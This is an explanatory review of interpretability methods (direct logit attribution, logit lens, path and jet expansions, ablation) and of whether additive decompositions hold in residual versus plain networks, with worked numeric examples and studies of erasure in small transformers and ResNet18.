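# Do interpretability decompositions carry over between neural networks with and without skip connections?

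## Skip connections, readouts and the decompositions built on them

To explain how a neural network produces its output, interpretability researchers often use an additive decomposition. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each layer or smaller component, and treat each term as that component's contribution. They can do this because most modern networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Some networks have altered skip connections or none at all, so the same decompositions may not be valid for them.

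### Plain layers and residual blocks

Let h stand for the state of the network at some depth, a long list of numbers, and h′ for the state one step later. In a plain network, each layer replaces the state:

h′ = F(h)

In a residual network, each block computes a change and adds it to the state it received:

h′ = h + f(h)

The bare h on the right is the skip connection.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the residual block to solve a training problem. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network increased its error even on the training data, so overfitting could not be the cause. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, a plain network of 56 layers had a higher training error than one of 20. In principle, the deeper network could match the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass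 the state through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. In a residual block, passing the state through unchanged only requires f to shrink to zero, which the team expected to be easier to learn.

Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters. On ImageNet, a task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, skip connections made almost no difference at 18 layers (27.94% error without them, 27.88% with them). At 34 layers, the plain network's error rose to 28.54%, while the residual network's fell to 25.03%. The team did not establish why deep plain networks train badly. They doubted the usual explanation, that the gradients that guide training vanish, because the gradients in their plain networks had healthy sizes. They also found that layer outputs were generally smaller in the residual networks, which suggests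 that each block makes a modest edit to the state. Such pairs would also suit a test of interpretability methods, but the study did not compare attributions.

A few months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, spelled out the property that additive decompositions use. Three residual blocks, starting from a state h₀, give

h₃ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + f₃(h₂)

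whereas three plain layers give

h₃ = F₃(F₂(F₁(h₀)))

The residual network's final state is a sum that includes each block's output as a separate term, while earlier layers in the plain network affect the final state only through the last layer's input. Later residual terms still depend on earlier ones, because f₃ acts on h₂, which already contains what the first two blocks added.

The sum is exact only if nothing changes the state after each addition. The 2015 design applied a ReLU there, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so for that design the sum is an approximation. The 2016 design moved the ReLU inside the block, where it acts on the input to f and doesn't affect the skip connection. The sum is then exact except at the few blocks that change the size of the state. The 2016 paper also shows how much training depends on the skip connection. A 110-layer network reached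 6.61% error on CIFAR-10 with it, but did not get below 20% when the researchers multiplied the skip path by zero.

### The residual stream and the readout

A standard transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is a residual network. Writers sometimes contrast "residual networks" with transformers, but by the first term they usually mean ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks that popularised the design. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one state vector for each token's position. Its attention layers move information between positions, its MLP layers process each position separately, and both add their results to the state vectors.

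Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the input embedding (the vector that initially represents the token) plus the outputs of all layers so far. An attention layer's output is itself the sum of the outputs of its heads, which work in parallel, so a single head can also be treated as a component.

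The readout is the last step from internal state to output. It is defined by the state it uses, the position of that state, the normalisation and the final matrix. To predict the next token, a language model takes the final state of the residual stream at the last token's position. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits affect them.

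Image networks use a different readout. The 2015 ResNets average the final state over all image positions, then multiply the result by a matrix with one row per category. A component's contribution to a category's score is therefore an average over the image.

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. RMSNorm omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The division complicates decomposition because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so normalising a sum does not give the same result as normalising its terms and adding them up.

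Transformers place this operation, written N below, in one of two positions:

- pre-norm: h′ = h + f(N(h))
- post-norm: h′ = N(h + f(h))

A pre-norm model normalises the residual stream itself only once, at the readout, while a post-norm model rescales the whole accumulated stream at every block. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) restrict their analysis in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* to pre-norm models, which they call "more unambiguously iterative" and say are by far the more common kind among leading models.

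### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

Direct logit attribution credits a component with the product of its output and the readout direction for a given logit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write the credit of a component with output c, for token t, as

credit = c · d, where d = (g / σ) ⊙ (wₜ − w̄)

Here wₜ is the output matrix's row for token t, w̄ is the average of all the rows, g is the learned gain of the final LayerNorm, σ is the standard deviation of the final state (with a tiny constant for numerical safety), and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting w̄ makes the credit measure how much the component raises token t's logit relative to the average logit. The method takes σ from the actual run and holds it fixed, although different component outputs would have produced a different σ. Holding σ fixed makes the direction d the same for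 every component, so the credits add up to the token's logit relative to the average logit. This still works with LayerNorm's mean subtraction and offset, since researchers can fold both into neighbouring weights.

Other versions leave out normalisation. Elhage and colleagues compute a head's effect on the logits by multiplying its output by the unembedding. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do the same and then split each head's credit by the prompt position its information came from. They used these credits to find heads in which a user's instruction outweighed a conflicting system instruction, then edited the stored values those heads draw on. On tests of such conflicts, compliance with the system instruction rose from below 18% to as much as 92%. This is evidence that the credits are useful for choosing where to intervene, but it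 doesn't establish that each credit measures a component's causal importance.

Accounts of the method's origin differ. Zeng and colleagues credit the 2021 transformer framework and a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues credit the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose work of 2020 introduced a close relative, the logit lens:

LogitLens(h) = N(h) W

where h is an intermediate state and W is the output matrix, set out so that each logit is one entry of the product. The lens treats an unfinished state as if it were the final one. Belrose and colleagues derive it by writing the final state as h plus all the updates still to come, and setting those updates to zero. On GPT-2, the readings move fairly steadily towards the model's eventual answer from layer to layer. On some other models they do not. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other language models, the top reading in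 more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

The lens reads the running sum, and direct logit attribution reads a single term of it. The change between two successive lens readings generally differs from the direct logit attribution of the block between them, because the lens divides each state by that state's own σ, while the attribution uses the σ of the final state.

Both methods also assume that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as final ones, so that the output matrix can be applied to either. Skip connections give some reason to expect this, because rotating the coordinates of a residual stream would require rotating every matrix that interacts with it. In a plain network, one layer can rotate the state and the next can undo the rotation without changing the output, but applying the output matrix between them would give meaningless results. Even in a residual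 network, the agreement is only partial. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states change with depth, so their tuned lens applies a separately trained map for each layer before the readout.

Elhage and colleagues took the additive structure a step further by splitting the output into whole paths through the network. If two residual blocks are linear, their combined action multiplies out like an ordinary product:

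(1 + f₂)(1 + f₁) = 1 + f₁ + f₂ + f₂f₁

Two linear blocks with skip connections give four routes from input to output, which go past both blocks, through either one, or through both. Two linear layers without skip connections give only one route, F₂F₁. Attention heads become linear once researchers fix the attention weights, which determine the positions a head draws on, at their observed values. MLP layers contain a nonlinear function, so they do not expand in this way, and the framework again sets normalisation aside. Direct logit attribution does not need the blocks to be linear, because it starts from outputs they have already computed.

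### Direct effects, total effects and ablation

In an ablation, researchers remove a component by replacing its output with zero, its average output, or its output on a different prompt, and then record what changes. Zero is the simplest choice, but the network may have come to depend on the average output as a constant offset. Replacing the output with zero would then remove that offset as well as the information specific to the prompt.

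The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when researchers remove the component's contribution at the readout only and leave all later components as they were. The total effect is the change when they remove the component and let everything after it recompute.

A toy network shows how a block's direct and total effects can differ. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and the readout returns the final state unchanged as the logit. Block one adds twice its input, bringing the state to 3. Block two subtracts half of its input, leaving 1.5. Direct logit attribution assigns 1 to the starting state, 2 to block one and −1.5 to block two. Removing block one's contribution only at the readout lowers the logit by 2, so its direct effect matches its attribution. If block two is recomputed without that contribution, it receives 1 instead of 3 and subtracts only 0.5.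 The logit is then 0.5, so the total effect is a drop of 1, half the direct effect.

With a real readout, even the direct effect can differ from the credit, because removing a component changes the final state's σ. The two are equal only when σ stays fixed.

The same toy network can also be described as two plain layers, one that triples its input and one that halves it. The output is still 1.5, but the second layer's output is now the entire logit, and the first layer's output of 3 is not a term in any sum. Setting the first layer's output to zero reduces the logit to zero, a drop of 1.5 instead of 1, because no skip connection carries the starting state past that layer.

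### Architectures by their route to the output

What an additive decomposition can use depends on what lies between a component and the readout.

| Architecture | Update of the state | Route from a component to the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm transformer | h′ = h + f(N(h)) | Addition only, then one final normalisation |
| Post-norm transformer | h′ = N(h + f(h)) | Addition, with a rescaling of the whole sum after every block |
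| Original ResNet (2015) | h′ = ReLU(h + f(h)) | Addition, with a ReLU after every block, then an average over image positions |
| VGG-style plain network | h′ = F(h) | Through every later layer |
| State-space model | Usually h′ = h + f(N(h)) across layers, plus a recurrent state across tokens | Addition at the same token; through the recurrent state to later tokens |
| Multi-stream transformer | Several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix at each layer | Addition, then repeated mixing |

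He and colleagues modelled their plain baselines on VGG networks, which stack small convolutional filters without skip connections. State-space models are language models that update a fixed-size memory at each token. The multi-stream design is called hyper-connections. A related design, attention residuals, replaces the plain sum with a learned weighted mixture of earlier layer outputs.

Some researchers argue that additive attribution depends on skip connections, because only addition carries a component's output to the readout as a separate term. Others object that even in a residual network these terms are not causal contributions, because later components respond to what earlier ones add. Still others argue that derivative-based methods work with or without skip connections, because they need only a differentiable path from the component to the output.

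Four questions divide them:

1. Does removing the skip connection change the network, or only the notation for it?
2. How far do normalisation and the rest of the readout determine the credit a component receives?
3. Does the decomposition still hold when a transformer has several residual streams, or a weighted sum in place of a plain one?
4. What becomes of it in recurrent language models, where information also travels from token to token in a state?

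## The view that additive attribution depends on skip connections

On one view, additive attribution works because of the skip connection and loses its meaning without it. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) states this dependence while discussing an older reading of residual networks as sums of small classifiers, which it describes as "available only because each block has the form x + MLP(x)". The argument is that a skip connection makes the final state a sum of block outputs, and that it also forces every layer to use the same coordinates, so the terms of the sum do not depend on how the units are numbered.

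### The unrolled sum

Write hₗ for the state after block l and fₗ for the function that the block computes. The sum for three blocks extends to n blocks:

hₙ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + … + fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

If the readout has no normalisation, a logit is the dot product of the final state with a fixed vector w, the output matrix's row for that output. The dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of its dot products with the terms, so

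logit = w · h₀ + w · f₁(h₀) + w · f₂(h₁) + … + w · fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first is the direct logit attribution of one block. With the embedding's term, n blocks give n + 1 terms.

For example, the state of a two-block network might be a pair of numbers that starts at h₀ = (1, 2), moves to h₁ = (3, 1) and ends at h₂ = (2, 2). The readout w = (1, 0) picks out the first number, so the logit is 2.

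| Term | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Output of block one | (2, −1) | 2 |
| Output of block two | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Final state | (2, 2) | 2 |

### Relabelling one layer of a plain network

A plain network can pass through exactly the same states. Suppose layer one turns (a, b) into (a + b, a), and layer two turns (c, d) into (c − d, 2d). Starting from (1, 2), they produce (3, 1) and then (2, 2). It is still possible to write

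h₂ = h₀ + (h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁)

because this holds for any three vectors of equal length. Applying w to each difference credits the layers with 2 and −1, as before. In the residual network, however, h₁ − h₀ is the vector that block one computes and adds to the state. No part of the plain network computes that difference, because layer one outputs h₁ itself.

We can swap the two hidden units of layer one, so that it returns (a, a + b), and adjust layer two to match, so that it turns (c, d) into (d − c, 2c). The two changes cancel, so the network computes the same function as before, but h₁ is now (1, 3) and the credits change.

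| Term | Credit before the swap | Credit after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 1 |
| Layer one | 2 | 0 |
| Layer two | −1 | 1 |
| Logit | 2 | 2 |

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, and training from a different random starting point could have produced either order. Yet layer one looks important under one order and irrelevant under the other.

Rescaling can distort the credits even more. In the original plain network, multiplying the first hidden unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten again leaves the output unchanged, but h₁ becomes (30, 1) and the credits become 1, 29 and −28. This works for both linear and ReLU layers, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number.

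### One basis for every layer

Suppose a researcher tries the same swap in the residual network by reordering the weights that write block one's output. The block's output changes from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), but the skip connection still adds h₀ = (1, 2), so the sum is (0, 4) instead of the swapped state (1, 3). To reach (1, 3), the block would also have to swap the part of the state that bypasses it, by adding a linear function of its input to its output. A theorem by Mijoski and Karbevski rules this out for gated MLPs without bias terms, which are common in current language models.

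Researchers can still reorder the hidden units inside an MLP block without changing its output, so every term of the unrolled sum stays the same.

They can also change the coordinates of the whole network at once. Let Q be any invertible matrix, and let the block be an MLP that reads the state through a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function s, and writes the result through a matrix B. Mijoski and Karbevski use the identity

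Q(x + B s(Ax)) = Qx + (QB) s((AQ⁻¹) Qx)

Under a change of basis by an invertible matrix Q, the skip connection carries Qx instead of x, and the block's weights become QB and AQ⁻¹. The same change must be applied to every layer, the embedding and the output matrix. The argument leaves out normalisation, and including it would restrict the choice of Q.

This change of basis leaves every attribution as it was. A block that used to output f now outputs Qf, and the readout w, treated as a row of numbers, becomes wQ⁻¹. The credit is

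(wQ⁻¹)(Qf) = wf

In the two-block example, let Q swap the two numbers everywhere. The starting state becomes (2, 1), the blocks output (−1, 2) and (1, −1), and the readout becomes (0, 1). The middle state is (1, 3), as in the relabelled plain network. The credits are still 1, 2 and −1.

This is the best argument for the view because it explains why a sum that can be written for both networks deserves more trust in the one with skip connections. Renumbering a layer's units leaves the function unchanged, so a credit that changes with the numbering cannot measure the layer's contribution to that function. This test is only a minimum requirement, since a credit can stay the same under every change of coordinates and still overstate or understate how much the output depends on a block.

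### Residual networks as sums of weak learners

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into one strong classifier by adding up their scores. Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, noticed that the unrolled sum has a similar form, since a residual network's final score is a single vector w applied to a sum of block outputs. They also pointed out that, unlike boosting, a residual network adds up features, which only become a score at the readout.

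To obtain weak learners in the usual sense, Huang and colleagues attached a temporary linear classifier to the state after each block. If wₗ is the classifier for state hₗ, it gives the score

oₗ = wₗ · hₗ

Apart from some scaling factors, a block's weak learner is the change in this score from one state to the next, oₗ₊₁ − oₗ. These changes add up to the final score because the scores in between cancel.

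The cancellation works for any sequence of states with a classifier attached to each, with or without skip connections. Huang and colleagues write down the form x + f(x) but never use it in their proof. So the remark by Mijoski and Karbevski is right about the sum with one shared readout, but it does not apply to the weak learners that Huang and colleagues define.

Separate classifiers even solve the relabelling problem. Suppose the classifier for h₁ in the plain example is (1, 0), which gives (3, 1) a score of 3. The swap turns h₁ into (1, 3), and retraining would give the classifier (0, 1), which also produces a score of 3. With the readout (1, 0) on the first and last states, the scores are 1, 3 and 2 both before and after the swap, so the changes between states remain 2 and −1.

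Training a separate classifier on each state gives a plain network stable scores, but they don't measure the same thing as direct logit attribution. Each change in score compares what two classifiers can extract from two states, so it depends on how they were trained. Direct logit attribution applies the network's own readout to the vector that a block adds, without further training. The skip connection allows the same readout to be used for every term.

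Huang and colleagues used their weak learners to train residual networks one block at a time. They proved that training error falls exponentially with the number of blocks if each block improves the score's agreement with the labels by some minimum amount and successive scores meet a technical condition. They tested the method on convolutional networks with 25 residual blocks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, block-by-block training reached 93.8% test accuracy, against 83% for ordinary training with the same number of updates. After long ordinary training, both networks reached 96.8%. On CIFAR-10, the network that started with block-by-block training finished slightly lower, at 88.1% against 90.0%.

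These results show that blocks can make successive improvements when trained to. They provide little evidence about the blocks that ordinary training produces. The experiments also included no plain network trained in the same way. Huang and colleagues discarded the temporary classifiers after training, so the finished network has only the shared readout.

### Paths through the network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, divided the network more finely, into paths that go through or past each block. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ such paths. The number that go through exactly k blocks, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) notes, is

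n! / (k! (n − k)!)

A residual network with ten blocks has 1,024 paths. Of these, 252 go through exactly five blocks and only one goes through all ten. Deleting a block leaves half of the paths, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network breaks its only path. Veit and colleagues used layer deletions to argue that the paths in a residual network do not strongly depend on each other.

They also reported that in a residual network with 110 layers, most of the gradient comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes this as explaining how such deep networks can be trained, since short paths still carry a usable gradient when long ones do not.

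The picture of paths suggests that the output is a sum with one term per path. That is true only if the blocks are linear. Consider the term for block two in the unrolled sum, f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)). To separate the path that skips block one from the path that goes through it, one would need

f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)) = f₂(h₀) + f₂(f₁(h₀))

Linear functions satisfy this by definition, but other functions generally do not.

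For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, block one outputs −2, and block two applies a ReLU to its input. Block two receives 1 − 2 = −1, so it outputs 0 and the final state is −1. The unrolled sum, 1 − 2 + 0, gives the same result. The path expansion replaces the last term with ReLU(1) + ReLU(−2), which is 1 + 0, so its four terms (1, −2, 1 and 0) add up to 0 instead of −1.

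The unrolled sum avoids the error by keeping f₂(h₁) as one term, so it cannot separate the embedding's effect on block two from the effect of block one's output.

The gradient result of Veit and colleagues avoids this error, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*. For a given input, the derivative of a residual block is I + D, where I is the identity matrix and D is the derivative of f. By the chain rule, the derivative of a stack of blocks is the product of these factors. Because derivatives are linear maps, the product expands exactly even when the blocks are nonlinear. With n blocks it has 2ⁿ terms, which match the gradient paths of Veit and colleagues one for one. The finding about short paths therefore concerns the output's sensitivity to small changes and does not divide the output itself into contributions.

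### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues propose a way to split the output into paths even when blocks are nonlinear. Their method uses Taylor series, which approximate a function near a chosen base point from its value and derivatives at that point. A truncated Taylor series of this kind is called a jet, and its order is the highest derivative it includes. For a function f, a base point a and an actual input x, the two lowest orders are

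- order zero: f(a)
- order one: f(a) + f′(a)(x − a)

An order-zero jet makes no correction for the distance between the base point and the actual input, while an order-one jet adds a linear correction.

To split f₂(h₀ + c), where c is the output of block one, the method takes h₀ and c as two separate base points. From each it computes a jet of f₂ at the full input h₀ + c. It then combines the two jets in a weighted average, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1:

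f₂(h₀ + c) = u₀ × (jet from h₀) + u₁ × (jet from c) + remainder

The jet from h₀ is the path that skips block one, and the jet from c is the path that goes through it. Repeating the procedure at the readout, where the final normalisation is also nonlinear, divides a two-block network into four paths. The equation holds exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever the paths leave out. How much the paths explain depends on the size of the remainder.

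In the ReLU example, the two base points are 1 and −2, and the actual input to block two is −1. At 1 the ReLU has value 1 and slope 1, so the order-one jet gives 1 + 1 × (−1 − 1) = −1. At −2 the value and slope are both 0, so the jet gives 0, which is the correct output. Putting all the weight on the second jet therefore makes the path expansion exact. Chen, Xu and colleagues prove that a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs has an exact order-one expansion of this kind, except at exceptional inputs. The weights on the jets may have to change with the input.

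An exact expansion can leave undecided how credit is divided between paths. If block one outputs 2 instead of −2, block two receives 3 and both order-one jets give 3. Any pair of weights is then exact, so the path that skips block one can receive 3, 0 or anything in between. Chen, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that expansions are not unique and let the researcher choose the order and weights. The skip connection therefore determines the credit of each block in the unrolled sum, but not of each path.

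Path expansions still depend on skip connections in another way, because skip connections provide the base points. The input to block two in a residual network is a sum, h₀ + c, whose terms serve as those points. Any smooth function has a Taylor series, but layer two of a plain network receives only the vector F₁(h₀), which has no separate terms to expand around.

The logit lens, the simplest case of the method, is the order-zero jet of the readout at an intermediate state hₗ. An order-one version adds the slope of the readout at hₗ times hₙ − hₗ. The earlier work, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also connects direct logit attribution and zero ablation to particular order-zero expansions.

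The order-one lens matches the model's output more closely than the logit lens does, but part of the improvement follows from its definition. In the example from the start of this section, the logit lens gives 1, 3 and 2 for the three states. The order-one lens gives 2 for all of them, because hₙ − hₗ contains every update the later blocks make. With a linear readout, it gives the final logit at every depth. In a real transformer, its values vary only because the final normalisation is nonlinear. A close match with the output is therefore weak evidence about what an intermediate state already contains.

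Chen, Xu and colleagues tested these lenses on GPT-2, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo 2.7B. They compared the logits from the expansion with the model's own logits using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Averages over 100 sentences were often between 0.85 and 1. In one example on GPT-Neo, the similarity was 0.993 and the top predictions matched at every position. In some tests they chose the weights for each input to minimise the remainder, which favours a good match. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, but multiplying all logits by the same number changes the probabilities. A higher order did not always help, and the 2024 version leaves out an order-two lens for GPT-2-large because its similarity was low.

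Other tests used paths without attention. On such a path the prediction depends only on the current token, so the researchers could run it on the whole vocabulary and get a table of likely token pairs without any text data. They built these tables with order-zero jets and equal weights. In the language models OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, the tables suggested that certain MLPs promote particular word endings. The researchers then removed those MLPs and measured the logits. MLP 6 in Llama-2-7B and MLP 3 in OLMo-7B both appeared to promote "-ing", but removing the first lowered the "-ing" logit by 14.61, while removing the second lowered it by only 0.58.

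Results were weaker for attention heads. In the 2024 version, Chen, Xu and colleagues used tables of three tokens to assign roles to heads in the first block of OLMo-7B, such as completing "into account". Removing four of these heads lowered the relevant logits by between 0.0001 and 0.157. They suggest that other components may perform the same roles, and that their tables covered only some of the relevant paths. The removals are better evidence than the cosine similarities because they measure the effect of changing the model. They support some of the roles assigned to MLPs but give little support to those assigned to heads.

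The paper also uses the tables to compare models. Safety training had reduced Llama-2-7B's score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, from 21.25 to 0. The share of probability that the tables gave to toxic word pairs barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most provocative prompts, the two versions produced toxic text 88% and 84% of the time. The paper concludes that the training hides toxic associations instead of erasing them. The prompt results support that conclusion without relying on the expansion. However, the tables cover only a small part of each model's computation, and according to the paper, the remainders are likely to be large in this use.

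All the models in these tests have skip connections. The experiments show that path expansions can be useful on residual networks, but not what the same procedure would miss on a network without skip connections.

### Which architectures meet the conditions

The unrolled sum is exact if the skip connection carries the state forward unchanged and nothing nonlinear acts on the state after an addition. The original 2015 ResNet meets neither condition.

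Some networks with skip connections apply a ReLU after each addition. Suppose one entry of the state is 1 and a block adds −3. The ReLU turns the result, −2, into 0, so the state falls by only 1. To make the contributions add up exactly, a researcher would have to include a term of +2 for the ReLU, and similar terms for the other blocks. These terms don't belong to any block, and each depends on the whole sum that reached the ReLU.

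The original ResNet also changes the width of its state between stages. A network can only add vectors of the same length, so the skip connection at such a point has to pad the state or multiply it by a matrix. Both operations are linear, so unlike a ReLU, they keep the terms additive. If the skip connection applies a matrix S, an earlier block with output f contributes w · (Sf). But the earlier states no longer have the right length for the final output matrix, so a researcher has to apply S to them first.

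Huang and colleagues model every block as x + f(x), with a constant width and no ReLU after the addition. Their sum therefore describes the 2016 redesign, except where its width changes, and only approximates the original network.

A pre-norm transformer meets both conditions from the embedding to the last block, and its state keeps the same width. Transformers with post-norm or hyper-connections do not, because they rescale or mix the accumulated state along the way.

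The additive decomposition thus fits the pre-norm transformer better than it fits the image network for which He and colleagues invented the residual block.

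## The view that additive terms are not causal contributions, even with skip connections

A pre-norm transformer meets the conditions for an exact sum, but some researchers doubt that the terms of that sum measure how much each component matters. Later blocks take the outputs of earlier blocks as input. They can cancel or transform those outputs, or change their own output when an earlier block's output is removed. Direct logit attribution does not account for these responses.

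Cancellation is the simplest case. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and the readout returns it unchanged. Block one adds 4, bringing the state to 5. Block two subtracts any excess over 1, so it contributes −4 and the logit is 1. Direct logit attribution assigns 4 and −4 to the two blocks, and these terms plus the initial 1 sum exactly to the logit. But block one has a total effect of 0, despite its direct effect of 4, because if it is removed, block two receives 1 and subtracts nothing, leaving the logit at 1.

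### Erasure in a four-layer transformer

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a similar case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model with a residual stream of 512 numbers. They started from a conjecture by Elhage and colleagues that some transformer components might free up space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote, since the components compute far more numbers than the stream can hold. Janiak and colleagues call this erasure, which they define as a component writing to the stream, later components using what it wrote, and an erasing component then reading it and writing its negative.

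To track how much of a component's output b is present in a state a, they used the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

If the state is (0, 1) and a head adds b = (2, 0), the ratio rises from 0 to 1. If a later head adds (−1.8, 0), the state becomes (0.2, 1) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

The team computed this ratio for every attention head and MLP on 300 samples of training text. The clearest case was L0H2, the third head in the first layer (the numbering starts at zero). The ratio was close to 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer, but the third layer's attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote outputs that opposed L0H2's output, and together they typically removed about 91% of it.

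The ratio could also fall if later heads wrote in the opposite direction for unrelated reasons. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the values that the six heads read, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the heads cancel L0H2's output largely because they read it.

Janiak and colleagues next compared credits for the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 text samples. They counted only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on reading L0H2. The erasing heads' credits had a correlation of −0.70 with L0H2's, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's credit.

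They also constructed prompts on which the attribution would mislead. They picked four tokens whose output directions resembled what L0H2 writes, and for each token wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction. One prompt described something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 raised the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But this attribution hardly changed when the researchers fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead of the prompt. The same replacement strongly changed the attributions of the four heads that ranked highest on these prompts.

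Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. The head has a direct effect by the usual definition, but the replacement test shows that this effect does not reflect information from the prompt. The erasure results suggest that other heads cancel much of the effect. The study covers one head in one small model, with tokens chosen to produce high credits, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

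### Overwriting in ResNet18

Convolutional networks may have a similar problem. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied how an 18-layer image network updates its state. The state consists of channels, each of which responds to some visual feature. For each channel at a given block, Longon generated one image that strongly activates the channel in the block's input, and another that strongly activates it in the block's own output before the addition. The mix ratio compares the channel's value after the addition on these two images:

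mix ratio = (value on the input's image) / (value on the block's image)

A high ratio means the incoming feature skips past the block. A ratio near 1 means the channel now responds to both the incoming feature and a new one from the block, and a low ratio means the block has overwritten the incoming feature with the new one.

Overwriting dominated in the blocks that change the width of the state. Most other blocks had a more even spread, but in the last block every channel had a ratio below 0.25. Overwriting matters for attribution because the final matrix has one fixed weight per channel and category. Using that weight to credit an early block assumes the channel still carries the feature that block wrote.

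The evidence for erasure is weaker than in GELU-4L. A low ratio can also arise when the block's own feature is much stronger than the incoming one. If blocks erase incoming features, their output in overwritten channels should fall as the input rises. Longon tested this on ordinary photographs, and only one of three blocks showed the pattern more in overwritten channels than in skipped ones. ResNet18 also applies a ReLU after each addition, and the study did not compute attributions. Longon suggests comparing a residual network with an otherwise identical one without skip connections, but the comparison would test how they recognise objects at different sizes.

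### Components that act through later components

A component can be important even if its output never resembles an answer, because a later component may turn that output into one. In that case, applying the output matrix directly to the first component's output measures only a side effect of what that component does.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, make this argument from models whose computations they could largely reconstruct. They trained transformers with one to four layers on tasks such as copying and sorting, then rewrote each model in a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The program has a separate variable for each path through the network, and it reproduces the model exactly if a linear operation can replace each normalisation. The researchers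 then replaced as many paths as possible with constants, while requiring the program to give the model's answer on at least 90% of inputs. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

A two-layer model that copies lists shows how a side effect arises. Given the list 14, 23, 6, 9, its first head stores the previous token at each position, so the position of 23 stores 14. After the model has repeated 14, its second head attends to the position that stores 14 and retrieves the token there, 23. In the reduced program, the logits depend only on the second head's output and a constant, so the first head affects them only by determining where the second head attends. Multiplying the first head's output by the output matrix would still give every token a score, but the scores would describe a path that the program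 does not need.

For MLPs that they could not replace with a simple known function, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues use a corrected projection, which follows the paths that remain in the program. Suppose an MLP's output v reaches the logits through a later attention head. If V is the matrix that turns what this head reads into what it writes, and U is the output matrix, the two readings are

- direct projection: U v
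- corrected projection: U V v

If V swaps two token directions, an output that seems to promote the first token actually promotes the second. When an MLP instead affects where a head attends, the researchers examine which pairs of inputs produce high attention scores.

The correction can fail if attention averages the outputs of several positions before another MLP processes them. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the method then cannot isolate the effect of one position. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) similarly says that a learned linear map could in principle correct for later attention heads that amplify a contribution or reverse its sign, but not for an output that points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it.

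The reduced programs show that a model can work without a direct path, but they may make this look more common than it is. Because the 90% criterion concerns the model's answers, a program can omit a path that shifts the logits without changing the answer. The method also works mainly on models that handle inputs longer than those in training. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model did so, and on nine of 14 formal languages.

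Guo, Du and Chen (2026) provide evidence from the trained language model GPT-2 small in *Beyond Importance*. They took prompts about facts, such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on another prompt. Replacing the first MLP's output in this example moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts, such swaps had a larger effect at the first MLP than at any of the other 23 attention and MLP layers, but direct logit attribution ranked the first MLP only 11th.

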